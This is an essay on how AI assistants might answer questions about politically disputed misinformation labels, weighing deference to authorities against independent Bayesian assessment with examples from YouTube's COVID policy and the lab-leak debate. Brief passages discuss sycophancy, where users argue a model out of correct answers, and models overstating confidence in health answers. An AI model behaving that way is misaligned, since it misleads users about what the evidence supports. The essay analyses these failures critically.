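# How AI assistants should respond when a disinformation label is politically disputed

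## What a disinformation label asserts, and why people dispute it

Governments, health agencies, social media platforms and fact-checking organisations publicly label some claims as misinformation or disinformation. Many people reject particular labels, and in the United States they often do so along party lines. The same people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about those claims. An assistant can defer to the body that issued the label, weigh the evidence itself, or describe the dispute without taking a side. The choice depends partly on what the label means, which is less settled than the official tone of most labels suggests.

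In the wider usage, misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it, and disinformation is such content spread with intent to deceive. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits misinformation to content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally. It defines disinformation as content that someone produces or spreads deliberately to deceive or cause harm. Under NIST's definitions, choosing either word for a false post requires a judgment about motive. The wider usage lets people call a post misinformation without that judgment, which is useful because motive is usually what outsiders know least about.

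A label publicly designates a claim as misinformation or disinformation, and the issuer is the body that applies it. A label is contested when people dispute its correctness or legitimacy along political lines. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated assistant gives each of a hundred claims a 70% chance of being true, about seventy of them are true. Most labels are yes-or-no, so an issuer that is 65% sure may publish the same label as one that is 99% sure.

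### Five assertions in one word

Suppose a viral post warns that a common blood-pressure drug causes strokes. A health agency labels the post disinformation and says that a foreign network is behind it and that platforms should take it down. The agency has made five claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

| What the issuer asserts | What bears on it | An objection to this assertion alone |
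|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | Trial data, medical records | "The trials do show more strokes." |
| The spreader knows it is false | Messages, earlier corrections, admissions | "She was wrong, but she believed it." |
| It has a certain origin | Account records, the first known posts | "Patients started this, not a foreign network." |
| It does harm | Prescriptions, hospital admissions | "Nobody stopped taking the drug because of it." |
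| Someone should restrict it | Law, values, the likely effects of removal | "It's false and harmful. Leave it up and answer it." |

In practice, some of these assertions can be true when others are false. The psychology paper *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* names lies and errors as the two dominant sources of misinformation. Either can produce the same false statement, so showing that a statement is false does not show that anyone lied. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of tools for coping with online content, says that the difference in intent is often hard to establish. It also lists a third category, malinformation, which is genuine information shared to do harm, such as a leak of private records. In such cases the first assertion is false, but the fourth may still be true. The fifth is a judgement about what people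 ought to do, so stroke data cannot settle it.

People's beliefs about a source's intent can nevertheless affect whether they judge its claims to be true. In *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*, Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023) showed participants claims of fact alongside the ground truth about each one, then asked whether the claim counted as true or false. Across two studies with 1,181 people, participants called claims false more often when they thought the source meant to deceive, even though they knew exactly how accurate each claim was. Readers outside a laboratory aren't given the ground truth, so their beliefs about intent probably affect their judgments more. If an issuer says "a hostile state is pushing this story", that describes the story's origin and motive, but many readers will take it as a finding that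 the story is untrue.

Users' objections to a label can be ambiguous in the same way. Someone who types "that was never disinformation" may think the claim was true, may think it was false but honestly held, or may be angry that a platform deleted their cousin's post. An assistant that always assumes the first meaning will often answer a question the user did not ask, and the user will reasonably conclude that the answer is scripted.

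### How a label reaches an assistant

Issuers of disinformation labels differ in what they know and what they want. A health agency has expert staff but also runs public health campaigns. An intelligence service may have evidence about origin that it cannot publish. Platforms apply rules to huge numbers of posts, often relying on someone else's verdict. Fact-checkers usually show their reasoning. In crowd systems such as Community Notes on the platform X, users write and rate corrections to posts.

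An assistant encounters the work of all these issuers through training data, retrieved pages, developer instructions and users' messages. If thousands of articles from one year call a claim "debunked", a model trained on them is likely to learn that association. A later correction may appear in far fewer articles, or may come after the training data ends. Retrieved pages, the search results that an assistant reads before it answers, can fix this, but a search may just as easily return the original fact-check with no sign that its publisher has since revised it. The company that builds or deploys the assistant can also instruct it, in text the user never sees, to follow a named health authority on medical questions. Users often repeat a label second-hand, naming the issuer only as "they" and leaving out the date.

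As a label is passed along, people often lose track of who applied it, when, and which of the five assertions the labeler had evidence for. An assistant needs to find those details before using the label as evidence.

### The dispute over the concept

Scholars disagree about whether an impartial observer could identify misinformation. The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker are among the leading defenders of the concept, and their best argument starts with clear cases. In a 2024 comment in *Nature*, they and several colleagues wrote that the evidence has established that the Holocaust happened and that there was no widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Some cases are harder to judge, but courts also face hard cases of fraud, and people don't conclude from them that fraud is subjective.

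On harm, the defenders have to answer the charge that false claims are only a symptom of existing distrust and division. In *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) call the choice between symptom and cause a false dichotomy, and they want researchers to separate the different dimensions of misinformation before judging its effects. They seem right about the logic, since distrust of doctors can make a parent receptive to a false story about a vaccine, and the story can then be the reason the child goes without it. How often that happens is an empirical question.

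Many defenders also want a wide definition. In Undark's 2024 podcast episode *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden argued for counting content that contains some truth but manipulates, misleads or leaves out context. By that measure, he said, people are exposed to far more misinformation than a count of wild conspiracy theories would suggest. In an article on the website of the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, the computational social scientist Jevin West similarly said that plenty of true statements are completely misleading.

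The philosopher Daniel Williams argues that if misinformation means outright fabrication, there is not much of it, and its audience consists largely of people already inclined to believe it. If it includes true but misleading content, it is everywhere, and the newspapers, universities and agencies that do the labelling produce plenty of it too. Whether a true report misleads depends on what its author left out, how much the omissions matter and what the audience already believed. Anyone judging that needs a picture of the whole subject, and on political subjects the parties dispute that picture, so a judge may be right but cannot claim to be neutral. Williams (2022), in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, adds that this focus distracts from more important ways in which information misleads, and from the competition to supply each social group with justifications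 for the story it already favours.

In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) question even verdicts of plain falsity. They take a finding of the form "factor x predicts belief in misinformation" and replace "misinformation" with "ideas that we, the researchers, personally find objectionable". They argue that the second sentence is as valid as the first unless the researchers have a method for establishing falsity that does not depend on their own leanings. Relying on fact-checkers or "the scientific consensus" only moves the problem, they argue, because someone still has to choose the fact-checkers and decide what counts as a consensus. Consensuses change, fact-checkers disagree with one another, and where they do agree they may share a bias. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science,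 ran into a similar difficulty when it tried out "information that counters the consensus in science" as an early working definition. Its chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged in the article on the Pulitzer Center site that this left open when something is a consensus and when dissent is legitimate, and the committee has since changed its definition.

The critics overstate parts of their case. Uscinski and colleagues write that if a claim were unambiguously false, nobody would believe it. This confuses the evidence with public opinion, since people believe things that an hour with the records would refute. The researchers also suggest that it might be impossible to know how often an "I know it when I see it" approach gets things right. For some claims, at least, anyone can check the old verdicts once better evidence arrives.

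The critics' complaint about wide definitions is harder to answer. They point out that when one word covers the false, the misleading and the manipulative, a reader who sees the label cannot tell which of these the issuer found, or whether the issuer merely disliked the claim. They want issuers to say something more specific, such as that fact-checkers dispute the claim or that it contradicts a scientific consensus, with the consensus defined. *Misinformed about misinformation*, an essay in a Harvard journal on misinformation, similarly asks researchers to state the assumptions behind calling content misleading and a population misled.

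For an assistant's purposes, defenders and critics of disinformation labels disagree less than they seem to. The defenders' case is strongest for clear factual falsehoods, and the critics' case is strongest for content that is true but slanted, or for questions that were still open when the label was issued. Users seldom ask about a label that everyone accepts, so the labels they ask about probably include a disproportionate share of hard cases. But a political dispute over a label doesn't prove that the evidence is balanced. For example, the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election is false, even though it is fiercely disputed.

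### How the word became partisan in the United States

"Fake news" was the first of these labels to become politically disputed. Researchers and journalists used it in 2016 for fabricated stories, and Donald Trump soon applied it to CNN. "Misinformation" became disputed during the pandemic, when federal officials pressed platforms to act against posts about COVID-19 and elections. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that the officials had in effect censored lawful speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing because they had not shown that government pressure probably caused the restrictions on their own posts, or that it was likely to do so again. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. People on both sides overstate the ruling, and an assistant would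 be wrong to call it either a vindication of the government or a finding of censorship.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that said the previous administration had infringed free speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the same day as an order requiring "truth-seeking" AI in federal purchasing. The plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

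NIST has acknowledged the instruction but has not yet finished carrying it out. In a notice above the online text of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency repeats the three deletions and says that a revised version is in progress. It posts a similar notice on the main page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, where it still offers version 1.0 for download and still lists the 2024 generative AI volume, which defines both misinformation and disinformation.

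Deleting the word "misinformation" from a guide does mean that many American readers now associate it with one political side, though it doesn't change whether any labelled claim is true. If an assistant uses the word freely in its own voice, some of these readers may stop listening before it gets to the evidence. Others may stop listening if it refuses to use the word at all.

### A sample question

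"They called the lab leak disinformation. Was it?"

The lab leak is the hypothesis that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Some issuers later withdrew the labels they had put on it. If a user says "they" called the lab leak disinformation and asks whether it was, nearly all the terms need clarifying. "They" could mean a platform, a health official, a group of scientists or a newspaper, and these did not all say the same thing. "The lab leak" covers an accident with a natural virus, an accident with an engineered one and, in some tellings, the deliberate release of a weapon, and the evidence bears differently on each. "Disinformation" implies that people were lying, which is separate from whether they were mistaken. The user might also be asking either what is true or what an issuer could reasonably have said in 2020 with the evidence then available.

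A user who types those eight words probably wants a direct answer, not a lecture on ambiguity. The assistant has to decide whose judgement to base that answer on.

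## The case for deferring to recognised authorities

The simplest policy is to defer to a recognised authority, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) on a virus or an electoral commission on a vote count. Deferring means adopting the authority's verdict because it is the authority's verdict. Philosophers have argued in its defence that, on most subjects, people who defer end up with more true beliefs than people who work things out for themselves.

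### Why a layperson should rely on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with beliefs people hold without having the evidence, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose A has researched a claim and has good reasons to believe it, while B has done no research but has good reasons to think A did it properly. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too, even if B could not do or assess the research and might not understand it. Anyone who denies this has to call a large share of the beliefs in any complex society irrational. They also have to accept that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each person can check a smaller share of what is known.

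Suppose B now reads up on the subject and finds an objection. B can put it to A, but only someone with A's training can tell whether it is sound. Hardwig concludes that B should accept A's ruling, even if the objection still seems good to B. Asking other experts about A only extends B's reliance on experts. Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

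Unlike Hardwig's layperson, an AI assistant can read the trial reports and follow the statistics. But it did not run the trial or examine the patients, and it has not seen an intelligence service's files. When a claim depends on that kind of evidence, the assistant relies on other people as much as its users do.

### Choosing between rival experts

Political disputes over labels often have experts on both sides. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts without becoming one, and lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

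Novices can't judge most of the technical premises in an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman is wary of judging experts by how polished they sound, because a coached witness can seem better informed than a real authority. An expert's interests are easier to check. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

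Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, though it is not obvious how someone who doesn't know a subject can judge an expert's past answers. His answer is that everyone can check some claims later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Many claims about epidemics and elections also become easier to check with time, and an assistant with access to old forecasts could check many of them.

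Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

If Y always copies X, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X when X is right and when X is wrong.

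As an invented example, suppose an agency endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its endorsement triples the odds that a claim is true, so a claim that started at 50% rises to 75%. If a second agency with the same record reviews the data independently and also endorses the claim, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 90%. If the second agency just repeats the first, the probability stays at 75%. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle that such repetition adds no evidence is not true in general, and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation does seem right, though, when an organisation has a rule of copying another's verdicts. If ten platforms label a post because one agency's guidance contradicts it, an assistant should count the guidance and the labels as a single verdict.

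### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a stronger form of deference than treating an expert's view as one consideration among several. She calls it pre-emption and adapts it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If I take someone as an authority, the fact that they believe a claim replaces my other reasons for or against it, rather than adding to them. I am justified in treating them this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. A review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* sets out a further condition, content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed something else, I would have had reason to believe that instead.

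The main argument for pre-emption is that it improves accuracy. Suppose an agency is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, an assistant is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Over a hundred questions, they will disagree on about 34, with the agency right on about 27 of those and the assistant on about 7. The assistant's own reasons change its answers only when they lead it to overrule the agency, and overruling the agency makes it less accurate unless it can tell which disagreements it is right about.

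The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that a person who disagrees with an expert can also withhold judgement. Zagzebski replied that authorities can do this too, by saying that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a person who defers to them should then withhold judgement as well. That is a good reply when an authority reports its doubts, but a yes-or-no label leaves them out. An assistant that defers should therefore look for the agency's full assessment.

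### Reasons specific to assistants

A person who misjudges a vaccine study misleads a few friends, but a model that makes the same mistake may repeat it to millions of people. If those people compare answers, their agreement will feel like confirmation, though by Goldman's reasoning it is no evidence that the answer is right. Deference protects users from the model's errors, but it also passes an agency's errors on to everyone who asks. The argument for deference works only if the agency errs less often than the model would, and that will vary by subject.

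Users can also argue a model out of a correct answer, because language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. An assistant that defers to an authority would change its answer if a user showed that the authority had changed its position, but not if the user only repeated an objection. Developers might get the same firmness by training models against sycophancy, so this reason for deferring may weaken over time.

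Public agencies also answer to legislatures and courts. In an April letter, Clyburn (2021), who chaired a House subcommittee on the pandemic, asked Paul Alexander, a former health department adviser, for documents and a transcribed interview about political interference in the COVID-19 response. Congress can question an AI company's staff, but it has no settled way to examine why a model rejected a particular study. Still, Clyburn was investigating whether political appointees had interfered with a health agency's work, which someone deferring to that agency would need to know. His inquiry had begun in 2020 and, he wrote, had met repeated obstruction, so an assistant answering questions that year could not have waited for the result.

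### YouTube's COVID-19 policy

During the pandemic, YouTube followed the principle of deference almost literally. It began removing COVID-19 videos in February 2020 and had removed about 200,000 by October, according to testimony quoted by Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. That October, it extended its rules to vaccine content that contradicted the consensus of health authorities such as the World Health Organization (WHO) or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats noted in a letter to Google. Gigafact's *Does YouTube consider World Health Organization health advice* quotes Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, telling CNN that anything against WHO recommendations would violate the company's policy.

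An earlier version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned content that posed "a serious risk of egregious harm" by contradicting guidance from local health authorities or the WHO. Moderators therefore only had to compare a video with the guidance, not assess the evidence behind it. Some of the banned claims were plainly false, such as that 5G networks caused COVID-19 or that nobody had died of it. YouTube also banned claims that any vaccine guaranteed protection, so the rule applied to people who oversold vaccines as well as people who attacked them. But the list also included the claim that "any group or individual has immunity to the virus", which, read literally, could cover someone describing the partial protection from a past infection. YouTube made exceptions for personal experiences and for videos that added context, such as the authorities' own view.

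YouTube permanently banned the commentator Dan Bongino in January 2022 after he posted two videos doubting that masks prevented the spread of COVID-19 (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2023 it removed an interview with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a presidential candidate, under its general vaccine rules. Kennedy later became US health secretary, with authority over the CDC. An assistant that deferred to whoever held that office would have had to dismiss his claims about vaccines in 2023 and adopt them as official guidance two years later.

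YouTube revised its COVID-19 misinformation rules as guidance and circumstances changed. *YouTube edits Covid-19 misinformation policy, removes forbidden Covid claims*, an article in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, compared versions of the policy and found that the company had dropped its ban on disputing the value of social distancing. YouTube ended several of its COVID-19 rules in 2023 and the last standalone ones in 2024, citing the reduced burden of disease. Its current medical policy no longer names the WHO, but it still defines medical misinformation as content that contradicts local health authorities' guidance.

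AP's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation* reports that in September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would offer a chance to return to creators banned under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, quoted the lawyers as saying that relying on health authorities had been "well-intentioned" but "should never come at the expense of public debate". The lawyers also wrote that the Biden administration had pressed the company over users' content. Raskin responded that 20 Alphabet employees had testified and none had described coercion.

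On 9 October 2025, YouTube began letting some creators whose channels it had closed apply for new ones. Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025) described the scheme as particularly focused on people banned for content that YouTube's rules now allowed. According to YouTube's announcement, successful applicants get a new, empty channel. They don't get their subscribers back, but they may re-upload old videos that meet the current rules. Creators must wait a year after YouTube closed their channel before applying, and on its help page YouTube calls the scheme a "gradual pilot" that not every eligible creator can use yet. An assistant is less able to make amends, because if it defers to guidance that an agency later withdraws, it usually can't reach the people who have already read its answer.

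### Bad authorities and divided ones

Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, objects to the idea that an expert's word replaces all of a person's other reasons for belief. A doctor might abuse patients and tell them it is treatment. A patient's sense that something is wrong may be the best evidence against the doctor, but a patient who has replaced their own judgement with the doctor's has already set that evidence aside. Likewise, an assistant that stops considering vaccine studies once an agency has taken a position cannot use those studies to notice that the agency is wrong.

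Even people sympathetic to deference take this objection seriously. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann (2021) describes a case in which trusted experts forecast a rain of millstones, and notes that most philosophers would take the forecast as an excellent reason to dispute the experts' authority.

Defenders can reply that a layperson who defers gives up only their own opinions on the expert's subject. Hardwig lets a layperson refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. An assistant could use evidence of these problems without examining the trial data. This is a good reply where misconduct leaves evidence, but it does little against honest error. Goldman also concedes that novices will struggle to detect a bias shared by a whole field.

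Authorities also disagree with one another. Hardwig accepts that a layperson then has no way to choose between them and should suspend belief if possible. YouTube's old policy named local health authorities "or" the WHO and gave no rule for conflicts between them, so a creator who repeated national guidance could in principle have contradicted the WHO.

Zagzebski's version has more trouble with reversals. Under content-independence, an assistant that accepted an agency's old position has the same reason to accept the new one, whatever caused the change. Deference should work this way when new trials caused the change, but it is harder to defend in the case of the CDC's 2025 reversal on vaccines and autism. YouTube's list of banned claims still includes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but in the United States it is no longer clear that the ban follows from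 YouTube's own definition.

### Which authority deserves deference

The position may be easier to defend if assistants defer to the wider scientific consensus instead of a single agency. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis argues for moving one's view towards "an idealized expert consensus" after working out which groups of experts are most relevant. On vaccines and autism, an assistant could then weigh one agency's reversal against the work of researchers and agencies in many countries. But someone has to choose the relevant groups, a difficulty Uscinski and colleagues raised about appeals to consensus. And in the first months of a pandemic there may be no wider consensus, only a few agencies working from the same early reports.

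The other reply is to defer to a process rather than an office. Tony Coady, a critic of Zagzebski's, pointed out that the people who hold power in an institution may not be its wisest members. She agreed that this was an important problem, and added that when those in power lead an institution's reflection, it is strongly biased towards keeping them in power. A sound process might include published data, outside review and a stated reason for each change of position. An assistant could then follow an agency's revised guidance if the change came after new trials, but not if it came after a new appointment.

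This is probably the best version of the position, but it loses some of the appeal of deference because the assistant has to examine the new evidence to know whether it explains a reversal. That is still a narrower task than judging the whole question from scratch, and the assistant can rely on the agency's expertise most of the time.

An assistant that defers to experts should do so only on questions in their field. Fileva argues in *What do experts know* that experts' positions often reflect values from outside their field. Virologists' training, for example, gives them no special authority on whether a platform should delete a post, so the assistant should defer to them only about the virus.

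On the lab leak, the assistant's answer would depend heavily on the date. In early 2021, an international team convened by the WHO called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", and an assistant deferring to the WHO would have passed that on. Today it might answer:

> The World Health Organization says the origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. Its expert advisers find that most available evidence points to a natural spillover from animals, but they have not ruled out a laboratory accident, partly because China has not shared information they requested. Calling the laboratory accident hypothesis disinformation therefore doesn't match the WHO's position.

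## The case for weighing the evidence independently

Independent assessment means treating a disinformation label as one piece of evidence and judging the claim on all the evidence. The clearest official statement in favour of this approach is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should have no more or less confidence than the evidence supports, "even if this is in tension with" the official positions of scientific authorities or governments, and should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. An assistant that follows this advice may still agree with a health agency nearly every time, because the agency's record is part of the evidence.

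Other commitments in the document seem to conflict with this. On political topics, Claude should by default be even-handed, lean towards balanced information, keep unsolicited political opinions to itself and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should also protect users' epistemic autonomy, meaning their ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Because Claude talks to so many people, Askell and colleagues explain, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Yet they also rule out giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people, which they call "epistemic cowardice".

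These commitments are compatible if an assistant handles facts and values differently. Askell and colleagues want Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. They add that Claude can respect users' autonomy and still say that some things are false. So if a user asks about a disinformation label, Claude could estimate whether the labelled claim is false, whether its author knew it was false, where it came from and what harm it did, and then set out the competing views on whether a platform should have removed it. The guidance is less clear when experts disagree, as they do about the lab leak. It then supports both a survey of views and a calibrated estimate, and Askell and colleagues do not say which should take priority.

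Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, reads the political guidance as a version of John Rawls's liberalism, which looks for principles that citizens with very different worldviews can all accept. (Rozenshtein's byline now lists him as an Anthropic employee.) Broad acceptability seems a sensible test for how an assistant should handle a dispute over values, but it is a poor test for facts, because a drug's effect on strokes does not depend on who can accept it.

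Anthropic may revise the wording, since it calls the constitution a living document and promises to keep a current version on its website. In late November 2026 that page, *Claude's Constitution*, still opened with almost the same preface as in January. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the document does not name anyone who must approve changes, so users have no guarantee that the clause about official bodies will survive. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the text, so the text is better evidence of the company's aims than of what Claude does.

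### How much a label should count

Askell and colleagues want people's trust in AI to depend on how reliable the AI is. An assistant can apply the same standard to the bodies that issue labels, using Bayes' rule:

odds that the claim is false, after the label = odds before the label × P(label, given that the claim is false) ÷ P(label, given that the claim is true)

A hypothetical issuer labels 80% of the false claims it reviews and 10% of the true ones. A user asks about a claim that, leaving the label aside, is as likely to be false as true. Out of 200 such claims, the issuer labels 80 of the 100 false ones and 10 of the 100 true ones, so 80 of the 90 labelled claims are false. The label raises the probability that the claim is false from 50% to 89%.

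Now suppose politicians pressure the issuer, and it starts labelling 50% of the true claims. It still labels 80 false claims, but also 50 true ones. Of the 130 labelled claims, 80 are false, so the label raises the probability that a claim is false to only 62%.

The issuer catches exactly as many falsehoods under pressure as it did before. An agency therefore can't defend its record just by listing the falsehoods it caught, because an assistant also needs to know how often the agency labels true claims. Pressure makes the absence of a label less informative too. If the issuer reviews a claim and doesn't label it, the claim has an 18% chance of being false without the pressure and a 29% chance with it.

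The result also depends heavily on the other evidence:

| Probability that the claim is false, before the label | After a label from the issuer without pressure | After a label from the issuer under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 15% |
| 50% | 89% | 62% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% |

When the other evidence strongly supports a claim, the claim is still slightly more likely to be true than false, even if a good issuer has labeled it disinformation. A claim is very probably false when the other evidence is strongly against it, even if the issuer was under pressure. People who dispute a label often argue that the issuer was biased, and sometimes they are right. Bias is a reason to give the label less weight, but it does not make the claim true.

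Nobody publishes error rates like these, so an assistant would have to estimate them from how an issuer's past labels turned out. It should use labels on similar claims, since an agency that reviews mostly absurd claims may have an excellent overall record but do much worse on claims that people still dispute.

### Five labels from one assessment

Suppose a health agency, two platforms, a fact-checker and a newspaper all publish the same verdict. If each of the five had examined the evidence separately, with the same error rates as the issuer that faced no pressure, each label would multiply the odds that the claim is false by eight, and together they would put those odds above 32,000 to one. But if the other four copied the agency, their labels add nothing, by Goldman's point about copied opinions, and the probability that the claim is false stays at 89%.

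Counting copies as separate findings does the most damage when the original verdict is weak. A label from the issuer under pressure multiplies the odds by only 1.6. An assistant that counts five copies of it separately will multiply by 1.6 five times and reach 91%, when the correct figure is still 62%. That is more confidence than a single label from the better issuer would justify.

Real cases usually fall between full independence and pure copying. Agencies that run their own analyses can still share an error if they all use the same early data or answer to the same minister. A body that checks a verdict before repeating it adds some evidence. If a fact-checker repeats all of an agency's correct labels but rejects a fifth of its mistaken ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 1.25, which raises the probability from 89% to 91%.

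An assistant can also count the same evidence twice. If it has read the trials behind an agency's label and already thinks the claim is less likely to be true because of them, it should not then give the label full weight as well. The label adds only what the agency knew beyond those trials, plus any greater skill the agency has in interpreting them.

### A reply to the accuracy argument for deference

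Supporters of independent assessment can also use Bayes' rule to answer Zagzebski's view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. In the earlier example, an agency is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and an assistant on 70%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the agency has a 79% chance of being right, so an assistant that weighs both opinions will always side with the agency, as a deferring assistant would.

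An assistant that weighs the evidence itself differs from one that defers to the agency in the confidence it reports. It can tell the user that the agency's verdict is 95% likely to be right when its own reading of the evidence agrees, and 79% likely when its reading points the other way. A deferring assistant can only give the agency's overall figure of 90% in both cases. On these numbers, weighing the evidence doesn't reduce accuracy, and it gives users a better idea of when to doubt the answer. This relies on the large assumption that the assistant knows how often it is right.

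### A procedure

An assistant will rarely have exact numbers for the formula, but it can ask the questions the formula makes important. The steps below use the viral post about a blood-pressure drug and strokes, with invented details.

1. Separate the assertions in the label. The agency said that the post was false and also that a foreign network was behind it. A user who takes the drug mostly wants to know whether it causes strokes, so the assistant should begin there. If the question is ambiguous, Askell and colleagues suggest a useful exercise for requests in general, which is to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.
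2. Find the evidence that the issuer had on the date of the label. Suppose the agency had two trials, each lasting six months. They could have revealed a large increase in strokes but not a small or slow one. The word "false" then went further than the trials did.
3. Ask whether the verdict was independent and whether the issuer had a stake in it. In this case the same agency had approved the drug, so it had a reason to defend it, and the platforms that removed the post had copied the agency. A regulator abroad had studied its own country's hospital records and found no increase. The assistant should treat these as two findings, and give the foreign regulator's more weight than the number of labels would suggest.
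4. State a confidence and explain where it comes from. Here the assistant might say that a large increase in strokes is very unlikely, and that a small one is unlikely but possible because the trials were short.
5. Say what would change the answer. If a five-year trial will report next spring, the assistant should mention it.

Even a sincere number can mislead people at the fourth step. Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that when an apparent expert states a probability, most listeners assume that a well-understood method produced it, because the probabilities they normally see come from weather forecasts, surgery statistics and polls. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed at a 0.05% risk of ruin. Users may well make the same assumption about an assistant that says "85%", so it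 should tell them whether the figure comes from a calculation or a judgement. A phrase such as "probably, but the trials were short" will often be more honest than a number.

The fifth step, in which the assistant lists the evidence that would change its answer, helps against sycophancy because the assistant can compare a user's objection with that list. It should change its answer when a user cites a new trial, but not when a user repeats the same objection for the fourth time. The list also gives users something they can check for themselves, which fits the constitution's emphasis on their autonomy better than a verdict alone.

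The second step is harder than it looks because a model's training data mixes what people knew in 2020 with what they learned later. An assistant can easily blame an issuer for ignoring a study that did not yet exist. To avoid this mistake, the assistant needs dated documents, but for many labels the issuer never published its reasons.

### Where a model's own judgement can fail

Askell and colleagues themselves list reasons to be wary of a model's independent judgement, though they are writing about actions. Their example is a model that finds, partway through a task, evidence that the company using it is committing a massive fraud. The model may lack context, be unable to check what it sees, or be the target of deliberate deception. It can also reach a bad conclusion through a series of plausible steps, and its errors can repeat across many conversations. Askell and colleagues therefore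 want Claude to keep a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour, which they expect to relax as tools for checking and sharing information improve.

An answer is less drastic than an action because the user can question or ignore it. Askell and colleagues make this distinction when they write that acting on such a conclusion could do more harm than discussing it. But all of these weaknesses can also affect an answer about a label. For instance, a user may supply a forged document.

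Overconfidence is probably the most serious problem. If the assistant that is right 70% of the time believes it is right 95% of the time, it will trust itself over the agency whenever they disagree, and its accuracy will fall from the agency's 90% to its own 70%. It then has no advantage over deference, and users can't tell this from its answers.

There is some reason to expect this error on medical questions. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, writes that AI almost never answers "we don't know", although much health knowledge rests on thin evidence. McNeil, who founded the health-evidence service Metafact, worries less about vaccines and autism, where researchers have decades of data, than about everyday questions such as whether magnesium helps people sleep. He adds that answers in private conversations go unchallenged because nobody else sees them. A claim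 about a new virus is more like the magnesium question than the vaccine one, because the evidence is thin when disinformation labels first appear.

Supporters of independent assessment can reply that developers can measure overconfidence and train against it. They can add that deference doesn't remove the problem, because an assistant that repeats a yes-or-no label also passes on any overconfidence behind it. Both points are fair, but developers can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, and a model that does well on those may still do badly on a live political dispute. Until there is good evidence that models are well calibrated on such disputes, an assistant should need a stronger reason to contradict a reliable agency than to agree with it.

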